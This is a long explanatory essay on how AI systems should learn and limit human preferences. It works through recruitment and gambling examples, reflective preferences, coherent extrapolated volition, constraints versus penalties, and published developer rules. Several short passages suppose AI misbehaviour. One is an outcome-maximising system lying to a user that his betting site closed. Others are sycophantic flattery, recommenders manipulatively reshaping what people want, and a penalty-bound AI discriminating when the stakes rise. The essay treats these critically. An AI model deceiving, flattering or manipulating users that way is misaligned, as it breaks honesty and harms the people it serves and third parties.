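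The same difficulty arises with money. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but rational choice theory gives no way to tell which figure is the mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy suppliers sell an identical product and a household picks the more expensive tariff, it is reasonable to assume the household wanted to pay less.

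The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, answered that nobody needs an inner agent to identify what someone would rationally prefer. A woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge would stop if she were fully rational. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they had criticised, but they didn't accept his answer. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops Hausman's side of the argument by defining rationality by how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever mental process produced them. The woman's purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her current ones.

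This approach avoids the inner agent but may give more than one answer. Tony intends to quit gambling but keeps opening the app. He could become consistent either by quitting or by no longer wanting to quit. To choose between the two, the article uses widely shared beliefs about what makes a life go well. Those beliefs favour quitting, but they are a standard from outside Tony's own preferences, the kind Sugden wanted to exclude.

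The objection is therefore strongest when a person's own attitudes don't settle the question. Fred wanted a diamond before anyone corrected him, and the tourist already wanted to stay alive. But Joe had no preference between cake and fruit until he saw the counter, so an AI that arranges his options will partly decide what he prefers. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids some of this criticism because it doesn't rank Joe's two snacks unless someone can show that he misunderstood one of the choices.

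### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed that a hypothetical AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future should carry out our "coherent extrapolated volition". This means roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. He would count a wish only if predictions of what people would want agree on it and it doesn't interfere with other people's wishes. The programmers could write in their own values instead, but people have often held moral beliefs that later generations found appalling.

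The clause about the people we wish we were requires more than information. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he did, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Ruth resembles Fred because she would disown her clicks by her own standards. Graham may have no wish to be fairer, in which case the method gives him no reason to change.

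Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people who act for one another should keep to short distances, because they predict unreliably and are too fond of interfering in others' lives. If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," a human helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky allows a superintelligent AI to look further because he thinks it would be nothing like a meddling friend. Today's recommenders and chatbots know far less about their users than his imagined machine would, so it is safer for them to follow his rule for friends.

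People may also reach different conclusions depending on what they think about first. Infante and colleagues recount how the statistician Leonard Savage, a defender of expected utility theory, gave answers that fit one of Allais's patterns. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each of the two choices, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he decided to ignore them, and he reversed one of his answers. If he had begun by imagining how it would feel to turn down a certain $500,000 and win nothing, he might have kept his answers and doubted the theory. Both approaches involve careful thought, and neither is obviously correct.

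Yudkowsky expected this problem and called it "spread". Different possible futures of the same person, he wrote, would probably design different AIs. He proposed that where predictions diverge, the system should leave people's options open rather than guess, and that if they are too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer. It should also need much stronger agreement to steer people towards something than to prevent something. If our distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

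This makes the proposal safer but less useful, because a cautious system may have very little to act on. Some disagreements are hard to see until people explain themselves. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. But some who wanted truth meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views included. People also disagreed about how human an AI should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. They might agree after years of shared reflection, but counting how many use the same word wouldn't show whether they would.

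### Asking people to think again

Developers can't consult a fully informed Ruth. They could try to infer her reflective preferences from her behaviour, which requires a theory of her mistakes, or they could get Ruth herself to reflect. For example, they might ask her again after a few days, give her the hiring figures, let her discuss them with other people or ask for her reasons.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues came close to testing the effect of a delay in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They asked members of the public to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life a transplant would add, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and participants could take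 up to five sessions within two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not remember them. The results cover the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly balanced. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of each comparison. So thinking for longer didn't reliably lead people to a fixed view, though the slower participants may have been the ones who were torn.

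The researchers also wanted to know whether people were changing their whole approach. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for thousands of new pairs of patients. Their measure of stability removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

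If the models from two sessions agreed on 80% of cases, and chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, stability would be 0.6. Average stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, but participants differed widely. About 150 were relatively stable by both measures, and they came to rely more on whichever feature they considered most important. Another 150 or so were unstable by both measures and kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. AI models trained on each person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, and in most tests those errors grew with time.

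The participants who simplified their approach may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of the questions about kidneys. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations. An AI should probably follow the later answers if people had worked out what mattered, but the earlier ones if they were tired. The participants received no new information between sessions, and nobody asked them to reconsider, so the study is better evidence of how answers change over time than of how they change on reflection. When a person's answers conflict, the researchers suggest pointing out the conflict to her. Bernheim and Rangel would say that how she resolves it is one more choice, but she might also explain that she had overlooked a patient's children the first time, which is the kind of evidence their rule needs.

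If people are given information to help them reflect, someone has to select it. Ruth would need figures on comparable candidates, and a misleading comparison could lead her to abandon a sound judgement. Organisers of deliberative polls try to deal with this problem by involving other people. They survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing papers that people on several sides have checked, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest choosing the people who give feedback to an AI by the methods used to select members of citizens' assemblies, so that they represent those the AI will affect. Discussion brings out facts that one person would miss, although a confident speaker can sway the group.

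Asking for reasons is the easiest of these methods to add to chatbot training. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a system in which raters must justify each ranking by scoring the answers against a fixed list of principles. The AI would learn to judge answers by each principle separately, and then how people combine the principles into an overall verdict. If Ruth had to score CVs for skill and experience before ranking them, a gap between her scores and her ranking would be easy to spot. But Graham could hide his motive behind a principle such as "fits the team", so whoever writes the list has a lot of power.

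People can also express distinctions in written answers that they can't express by choosing between two responses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do if someone asks. But their respondents wrote about 40 words each, in a survey of around 20 questions that took a median of 13 minutes. The researchers describe the answers as "top of mind", so asking people about their values is not enough to make them reflect.

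### When the AI changes what people want

An assistant that helps Ruth reflect will also influence her conclusions. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI developers wrongly treat preferences as fixed and try to discover them. They describe preferences as having layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. Tony, for example, wants to place a bet, hopes to save some money, thinks of himself as a dependable husband and values security. Every layer can change, and using an AI helps to change them. In Kanwal and Tran's example, YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend.

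Even a neutral-looking question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Other experiments found that after a difficult choice, people often come to like the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. So if an AI asks Ruth what she would want on reflection, the wording of its question may help create the preference it records.

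They conclude that developers should consider how a system changes its users' preferences over time, as well as whether it satisfies them. People should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on good evidence and not come from manipulation. Endorsement is a weak safeguard by itself, because a system that changes what people want may also change what they approve of. The new fan may be delighted with her weekend, and the philosopher Krister Bykvist would take her delight seriously. He argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a life should be judged by how people feel about it while they are leading it, not by how they would have felt if they had never led it. An AI company could exploit that principle by making its users easy to please.

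Asking people in advance which kinds of influence they accept gives better protection. Yudkowsky's proposal includes a similar condition, that people's wishes be extrapolated only in ways they would want. Tony might agree on Sunday that an assistant may show him his losses but may not shame him or contact his wife. His agreement would give him a say in how the resulting preferences came about, though it would not prove that they were his true ones.

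### What a correction might throw away

Conitzer and colleagues doubt whether developers should correct people's feedback at all. Correcting it assumes that some psychological effect is hiding people's true values, and they ask whether those values are real. They worry that a correction could remove valuable information, and that someone could use corrections to delete inconvenient feedback. They mention research in which people became indecisive when choosing who should get a kidney. Someone who can't decide between two patients may be accurately reporting that neither has the stronger claim, and an engineer who treated the indecision as noise and averaged it away could lose that information.

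Bernheim and Rangel's method offers a partial answer. It would let an analyst provisionally set aside a choice when people broadly agree that the conditions made it hard to think clearly. Anyone who disagreed could put the choice back and see whether the conclusion changed. The two sides could then argue about a narrow factual question, such as whether the person had understood her options. An AI developer could do the same by keeping the original data, recording every exclusion and its reason, and training the system with and without the excluded choices.

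That discipline would help Ruth, since a developer could test whether she had overlooked qualifications. It would not justify discarding Graham's clicks, because he understood his options and would make the same choices again. Some prejudices and some preferences people formed by getting used to having little survive reflection.

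## The case for limiting which preferences an AI may serve

Graham's prejudice would survive reflection, so under a theory of reflective preference, the recruitment site should help him. Defenders of normative constraints say the site should refuse, because the applicants have a claim to fair treatment whatever Graham wants.

### Preferences that survive reflection

Some philosophers would say that Graham had not finished reflecting. Immanuel Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen all held, in different ways, that people's goals can be irrational, as well as their means. On this view, someone who neglects his health and friends to count the blades of grass in a field is irrational even if he has all his facts right. Gabriel doubts that AI developers could rely on this view. Many people follow Hume in denying that goals can be rational or irrational, and those who reject Hume's view disagree about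 which goals are rational.

Malicious preferences also show up in behaviour. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic experiments, such as "money burning" games, in which people make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. By Samuelson's test, these people reveal a preference for doing harm.

Other preferences survive reflection because people have learned not to want much. Imagine Nadia, a qualified accountant from the minority that Graham avoids. After three years of rejections, she stopped applying for accountancy jobs and now looks only at clerical ones. She knows what accountants earn and says truthfully that she no longer wants the career. The recruitment site learns from her clicks to show her clerical work, and it would learn the same from a careful interview about what she wants on reflection.

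Nadia has an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to deprivation or a lack of options. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In a passage Gabriel quotes, Sen observed that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone with better luck. Martha Nussbaum wrote about a woman at an Indian brick kiln who did not object that men earned more and that only men could move up to better jobs.

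People can adjust their preferences without having suffered an injustice. Elster distinguished the fox's unwitting resignation from a deliberate effort to want what one can have, and a pianist who takes up singing after injuring her hand may have no regrets. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) credits Elster with stressing that when someone's preferences change, an observer has to choose a perspective from which to judge her welfare. The younger Nadia might be depressed by what her older self searches for, and the older Nadia might think she used to be naive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that when people adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, their new preferences are no more informed or rational than their old ones, so we can't decide which to follow on those grounds.

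A constraint could avoid the need to choose between the two Nadias. For example, a rule might require the site to show accountancy jobs to every qualified accountant. Nadia could still ignore them. The rule would protect her options without requiring anyone to judge her present wishes mistaken.

### Six things an AI could follow

Gabriel reaches the case for constraints by comparing six possible goals for an AI and finding a difficulty with each.

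| What the AI follows | What it does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | What the user tells it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| **Expressed intentions** | What the user means | The user may intend harm or be misinformed |
| **Revealed preferences** | What the user's behaviour suggests | People choose badly for many reasons |
| **Informed preferences** | What the user would want if rational and informed | The user might still want to harm someone |
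| **Interests** | What is objectively good for the user | Stealing may be in the user's interest |
| **Values** | What it morally ought to do | People disagree about morality |

He has three moral objections to following revealed preferences, and Tony, Graham and Nadia each illustrate one. First, people prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or extreme impatience, or because they want to hurt themselves. Second, they have preferences about other people's conduct, such as strangers' sex lives, and an AI that automatically counted these could restrict those people's freedom. Third, people who have had few opportunities may want less than they deserve. A practical objection is that behaviour provides little evidence about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies, in which the right choice may matter most.

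Gabriel prefers the last goal in the table, partly because it leaves room for the others. He cites John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. An AI designed this way would follow the user's wishes on most questions and use moral principles to decide which wishes it should not serve. Its developers could build in those principles by having it ignore certain preferences or by forbidding certain actions.

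### Ignoring some preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, who distinguished people's true preferences from their manifest ones, wanted society to satisfy preferences in general but ignore those that came from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". His reason, which Russell quotes in *Human Compatible* (2019), was that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else.

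Russell shows what such preferences do to a calculation with a simple model of two people. Applied to Graham and Nadia, it looks like this:

$$U_G = w_G + C\,w_N$$

Here $w_G$ and $w_N$ measure how well Graham's and Nadia's own lives are going, and $U_G$ is Graham's overall utility. The "caring factor" $C$ is positive if he is pleased when she does well, zero if he is indifferent and negative if he is pleased when she does badly. Suppose Nadia cares only about her own life. An AI that adds up their utilities will then maximise

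$$w_G + (1 + C)\,w_N$$

If $C$ is −0.2, Nadia's well-being counts for 80% as much as Graham's. If six people felt about her as he does, her well-being would count for $1 - 6 \times 0.2 = -0.2$, and the AI could raise the total by making her life worse. Adding up everyone's preferences can therefore harm an unpopular minority. Harsanyi's exclusion sets every negative caring factor to zero, so Nadia counts fully however many people dislike her. Russell accepts that designers may reasonably put a cautious "thumb on the scales" in this case.

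He is less sure about envy and pride, which are far more common than sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Most envy is milder, and it often works against affection. Suppose Alice gives a weight of 0.3 to Bob's well-being, but her pride gives the same weight to how much better off she is than him. The two cancel out, and she acts as if she didn't care about his well-being. An AI designed to serve her kindness but not her pride could not separate them by observing how she treats him. Pride also explains why people want Olympic medals and prestigious degrees, so an AI that ignored it would misinterpret much of what they do.

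The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin excluded kind preferences as well as cruel ones. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person gets herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. If society counts external preferences, a person's share depends on how much other people like or respect her. Suppose Nadia and another applicant are equally good, but the other applicant has forty friends who hope she gets the job. Counting their hopes would decide the matter against Nadia, which seems unfair even though nobody involved is malicious. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng similarly argued, in a reply to Harsanyi, that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether kind or malicious.

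Russell still counts people's concern for others, and he notes that the results may look unfair. If Bob cares about Alice and she cares only about herself, an AI that adds up their utilities will typically leave Bob with less. In this simple model Bob doesn't mind, just as a father might not mind giving up sleep for a newborn. But the same calculation would reward selfish people for living among generous ones, so Dworkin's broader exclusion has an advantage when strangers compete for something like a job.

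Graham could get around either exclusion by describing his preference differently. He might say that he has nothing against the minority but feels more comfortable in an office full of people like himself, which sounds like a personal preference. Dworkin argued that some personal preferences are parasitic on external ones, meaning that people would not have them unless they already thought less of someone else. To apply Dworkin's rule, an AI would need to know why Graham feels more comfortable, which it can't learn from his clicks.

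The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. He defended some of it by appealing to people's own preferences about what they want. For example, a smoker may wish he did not crave cigarettes, and ignoring the craving respects that wish. This defence covers Ruth and Tony but not Graham, who is content with his preferences. Filtering his preferences has to be justified by what he would do to the applicants.

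Developers could launder preferences by editing training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes two potentially cheap measures: filtering out human feedback that could select for spite, and not selecting AI agents by how much they outperform one another. The paper also considers the risk that a less spiteful AI would be easier for others to exploit, but suggests that this doesn't make the measures harmful overall.

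### Forbidding some actions

Goodin contrasted filters on the preferences that go into a decision with filters on its results, such as constitutional rights. Rights of this kind are what Robert Nozick called side-constraints: they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, including a good one. Engineers can write such a limit as a bound on what the AI maximises. Let $U(a)$ be the value to Graham of a ranking $a$, and let $V(a)$ be the number of applicants it marks down because of their ethnicity:

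$$\max_a \; U(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(a) = 0$$

A penalty looks similar but works differently:

$$\max_a \; \bigl[\,U(a) - \lambda V(a)\,\bigr]$$

The penalty for marking down one applicant is $\lambda$, which is 10 in the invented figures below. The last column shows the scores when the rankings matter twice as much to Graham and the penalty stays the same.

| Ranking | Value to Graham | Applicants marked down | Score with penalty | Score if the value to Graham doubles |
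|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As Graham likes it** | 100 | 4 | 60 | 160 |
| **Compromise** | 88 | 2 | 68 | 156 |
| **Equal treatment** | 70 | 0 | 70 | 140 |

With the original figures, the penalty and the bound both lead to equal treatment. When the stakes double, an AI facing the penalty marks down all four applicants, because Graham's gain now outweighs the penalty. The bound still allows only equal treatment, however much he would gain. A penalty above 9 is enough to prevent the failure at the original stakes, and one above 18 is enough when they double, but no fixed penalty is high enough for every possible stake.

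A limit on the AI's actions also doesn't depend on the user's motives. The site can refuse to mark applicants down for their ethnicity whether the user is Ruth, who does it out of habit, or Graham, who does it out of hostility. It can still learn from either of them whether a job needs sales experience. Excluding malicious preferences would require the AI to tell the two motives apart.

However, a bound is only as good as the definition of $V$, which requires somebody to decide which applicants are comparable and what counts as marking them down because of ethnicity. Gabriel points out that the most promising technical methods require engineers to specify constraints fully in advance, and that the resulting systems tend to respect them only approximately. If engineers draw a bound in the wrong place, the system is still required to respect it, however large the benefit of crossing it. That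 is a good reason to use few bounds and leave most disagreements to ordinary weighing.

### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should align AI with a short list of standards instead of aggregated human preferences. They say an AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, using only means that are accurate, honest and lawful. They call these four standards a floor. The AI may not trade accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for a better result, and it can refuse when no helpful answer meets the standards.

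Kazeev and Phan begin by showing how widespread harmful preferences are. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe children need physical punishment to be brought up properly, and that roughly 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan regard such behaviour as a reasonable response to bad institutions, much as Nadia's searches are to employers like Graham. But an AI that helped everyone hire through connections would keep those institutions going. They also object to the idea that an AI becomes fair by representing every group's majority view, because it would then offer a choice of biases instead of removing them.

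The floor leaves a lot of room for variation. An AI should adapt its language and assumptions to local customs and respect genuine trade-offs, such as growth against conservation or independence against duty to one's family. Kazeev and Phan would treat a value as one of these trade-offs if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and the AI can take either side while remaining accurate, competent, honest and lawful.

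This floor probably would not stop Graham in a country where discrimination in hiring is legal. Lawfulness, as Kazeev and Phan define it, mainly means not undermining predictable and impersonal rules, for example by faking evidence or arranging bribes. A company that openly rejected every minority applicant would be applying a predictable rule. Accuracy would stop the AI from claiming that Nadia was less qualified, and honesty would stop it from hiding the reason for her low ranking. But the AI could truthfully report that she was as qualified as the person ranked above her and that Graham had asked for that order.

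The competence floor doesn't rule out the ranking either, because Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure success. If Ruth wants the best recruits, an AI that copied her bias would be incompetent, so the floor protects Nadia from that bias. But Graham's goal includes keeping Nadia out, so an AI that helped him do so would be competent by this measure. His preference also seems to meet the two conditions for a legitimate trade-off, since Kazeev and Phan say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark.

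They clearly don't intend this. They say that their commitments would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, and they object to an AI that reproduces misogyny. They also say that developers should keep separate safeguards against lawful but harmful outputs. But the four standards don't lead to these conclusions without another one, such as a rule that equally qualified people deserve equal consideration. That rule is a moral commitment, so its defenders have to argue for it on moral grounds, since nobody can check it against reality like a weather forecast.

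### Norms that people negotiate

One way to arrive at such a commitment, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, is for everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate the norms it follows. These norms would suit the system's role, so a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, while a general assistant would follow a shared ideal of good assistance. The assistant would respect its user's values and admit when it didn't know them, but it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone and refuse to help if he insisted.

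Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot developers already do some of this without describing it that way. When developers ask raters which answer is more harmful, the raters are usually applying a standard, not reporting what they personally want. But the majority may apply the standard badly. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system that counts every rater equally will learn to miss them too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the groups most likely to suffer the harm, who are also likely to know more about it. When raters seriously disagree, developers might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

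Negotiating a norm for hiring would mean asking applicants as well as employers. On one version of the proposal, the norm must be one that nobody can reasonably reject. Nadia has a strong reason to reject a site that marks her down for her ethnicity, while Graham's complaint is that he would have to consider her fairly. If he calls that complaint reasonable too, the theory needs an account of reasonableness that rules it out, and that account will contain a moral judgement about equality. Negotiation therefore still depends on a moral judgement, though it makes the judgement public and gives Nadia a say in it.

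Kazeev and Phan make the same point, warning that people with bad values may negotiate norms that endorse those values. People may also fail to agree at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, and that disagreement often does little harm because each side can run its own AI. This works for two households that want different cooking assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that disagreement is more dangerous when an AI seriously affects outsiders, as Graham's does, but they hope that people will at least agree on minimum standards.

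### Who decides, and for which cultures

Gabriel would object to anyone imposing the true morality on everyone else, even if they had found it. Reasonable people would still disagree, and he thinks a powerful technology built on one group's moral doctrine could become a form of domination. The economists Korinek and Balwit likewise warn in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) that imposing a bad formula for social welfare does harm even when well intended.

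Gabriel considers several fairer procedures. One is to look for principles that people from different traditions already support for their own reasons, such as basic human rights. Another is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might be either Graham or Nadia would have little reason to allow ethnic discrimination, since she would be risking her own career to protect an employer's comfort. People could also vote or deliberate, although a vote alone would not protect a minority from a prejudiced majority.

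None of these procedures is free of cultural influence. A review that Gabriel cites found that 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI converged on five principles, including fairness. But companies had written the largest share, regions such as Africa and South America were little involved in the discussion, and the guidelines differed about what the principles meant. Kazeev and Phan admit that their own minimum standards belong to a tradition, but argue that these standards have external tests, whereas substantive values such as gender roles can only be a matter of preference. That is a fair defence of accuracy, but not of equal treatment, which has no external test either.

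Russell has suggested that a machine could handle cultural differences without a fixed list of values. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he said that an AI maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect Chinese values when its action affected only Chinese people and American values when it affected only Americans. This works better between countries than within them. If most people in a country despise a minority, an AI that reflected local values would give weight to that contempt, unless its designers had already excluded it, as Harsanyi recommended. Russell's proposal therefore needs a limit on which preferences count, and the limit has to apply in every country.

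Even without such limits, someone is already deciding whose values count, though critics of limits sometimes assume that the alternative is neutral. Kazeev and Phan point out that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters the developers could afford to hire. A published rule at least gives other people something to challenge.

### Protecting people from themselves

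A limit that protects third parties does not justify stopping Tony if he bears the losses himself. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi argues that we can learn whether a drug user would be better off quitting only by finding out what the user himself concludes after careful thought, and that we must accept the answer either way. He would exclude malicious preferences to protect their victims, but he has no equivalent rule against pleasures that hurt only the person who enjoys them.

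Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for AI agents that make risky decisions. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has one that its developers set or restrict. Tony's proxy might gamble as recklessly as he does. A tool could come with a limit on losses, as a power saw comes with a guard. He would know about the limit before choosing the tool and could choose another. This makes the tool less paternalistic than an assistant that claimed to serve his wishes but secretly overruled them.

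An AI that aimed only at good outcomes might well deceive its users. Kazeev and Phan observe that patients can find it easier to stick to a treatment when they are overconfident in it, so a system that maximised health would learn to exaggerate. It might tell Tony that his favourite betting site had closed. They compare this paternalistic deception with sycophancy, in which an AI seeks its user's approval by agreeing with or flattering them more than the facts warrant. They propose making honesty a constraint rather than one goal among several, so that the AI may not lie to Tony however much he would benefit.

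They would still let the AI choose what to emphasize and when to reveal things, as an honest doctor does. This leaves it many ways to steer people, as with the survival and death rates that Kanwal and Tran discuss. They also concede that the standard of honesty can't be absolute in practice, because customers would stop using an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. The assistant may write the pitch but may not invent a testimonial. Their limit therefore prohibits outright falsehood but restricts persuasion much less.

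### Silencing inconvenient views

The power to exclude preferences can be abused. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, criticised Harsanyi for leaving out decisions that people make rashly or in great excitement. He thought this made Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. Someone who controlled the exclusions could describe protesters as overexcited and discount what they wanted.

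Harsanyi's list of antisocial feelings carries the same risk because it includes resentment. Nadia may resent employers who turned her away, and her resentment is evidence that they treated her unfairly. A system that removed angry feedback from its training data could remove the complaints of the people it was supposed to protect. Conitzer and colleagues worry that developers could use corrections to delete inconvenient feedback, and that worry applies here too.

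Limits on actions are safer in this respect. A rule against marking Nadia down leaves both her complaints and Graham's opinions in the record, and he remains free to argue that the law should change. Outsiders can test such a rule by submitting matching CVs, but they can't easily find out which preferences a developer has discarded. Kazeev and Phan recommend publishing each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can contest it. Publication doesn't guarantee that the developer will listen, and a government may order a company to make its AI endorse false claims. They write that the company must then obey or leave the market.

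### What developers have written

AI companies already publish rules of this kind. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that it doesn't want Claude to do this. It accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. Tony could therefore expect Claude to express honest concern about his gambling, but probably not to refuse to discuss odds.

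The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create biological weapons. Anthropic describes these as bounds on what Claude may do, not considerations for it to weigh against others. Discrimination in hiring is not among them. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to discriminate illegally against their users, but here Graham is the user and Nadia is a third party. Her protection comes mainly from Claude's general judgement, with Claude weighing fairness and equal treatment alongside many other values. In the terms used above, this is closer to a penalty than a bound.

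In its 2025 rules for its models, the Model Spec, OpenAI instructed them not to flatter users or encourage isolation or emotional dependence. It also told them to treat similar cases consistently and avoid unfair discrimination, giving hiring decisions as an example. But this rule covered the model's own decisions, and the model could still support users' goals within applicable laws and norms. A model that ranked the applicants itself would have to treat Nadia equally. If Graham had already ranked them and only wanted help with the rejection letters, in a country where his ranking was legal, it is less clear that the rule would protect her.

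## Whether an AI can tell a bias from a preference

A rule against ethnic discrimination allows a recruitment site to treat Ruth and Graham alike without knowing why either skips a CV. But no such rule covers most of what an AI learns from people. To work out how much Ruth values sales experience, or whether Tony would welcome a betting offer, the AI must judge which parts of their behaviour show what they want and which are mistakes.

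### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including her errors. A grandmaster and a beginner may both want to win at chess, in which case they have the same reward function but different planners. Together, the two parts produce a policy $\pi$, which lists what the person does in every situation:

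$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows only $\pi$ has to work out both $p$ and $R$, like someone who has to name two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the easiest case, in which the AI already knows the whole policy and can predict every action. It still can't identify the reward function, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. The table applies their three most extreme pairs to Ruth.

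| | What Ruth wants | How she chooses | How an AI should serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully rational** | To do exactly what she does | She takes the best option | Help her to carry on |
| **Fully anti-rational** | To do anything except what she does | She takes the worst option | Do something else |
| **Indifferent** | Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted | It makes no difference |

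Nobody would believe any of these about a colleague, but more ordinary explanations are just as hard to separate. The Boltzmann formula put the whole gap of 0.89 units in Ruth's clicks down to dislike. If engineers add a term for a bias against minority candidates, the clicks determine only the total:

$$\text{dislike} + \text{bias} \approx 0.89$$

Graham has a dislike of 0.89 and no bias, while Ruth has no dislike and a bias of 0.89. Another manager might want to hire more minority candidates, with a dislike of −0.5, but have a bias of 1.39. All three would click in the same way, because their dislike and bias add up to 0.89. With a million more clicks, an AI could estimate that total more precisely, but it still couldn't tell how much was dislike and how much was bias.

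Researchers can resolve much of their uncertainty about a rational person's goals by watching her in more situations. That doesn't work when they don't know how rational she is, and a wrong guess can lead to very large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about AI systems that receive corrupted rewards to show that if an AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest loss possible.

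### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate them. Any pair that reproduces Ruth's behaviour is enough to generate her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The programs for the three extreme pairs are hardly any longer than that. For the fully rational pair, the program needs only her policy, an instruction to give one point for following it, and an instruction to choose whatever scores highest.

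A believable account of Ruth would probably need a much longer program. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much those people would pay for things. A full account would have to include how strong this bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it varies between people. It would also depend on who was judging. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people who made Allais's choices changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

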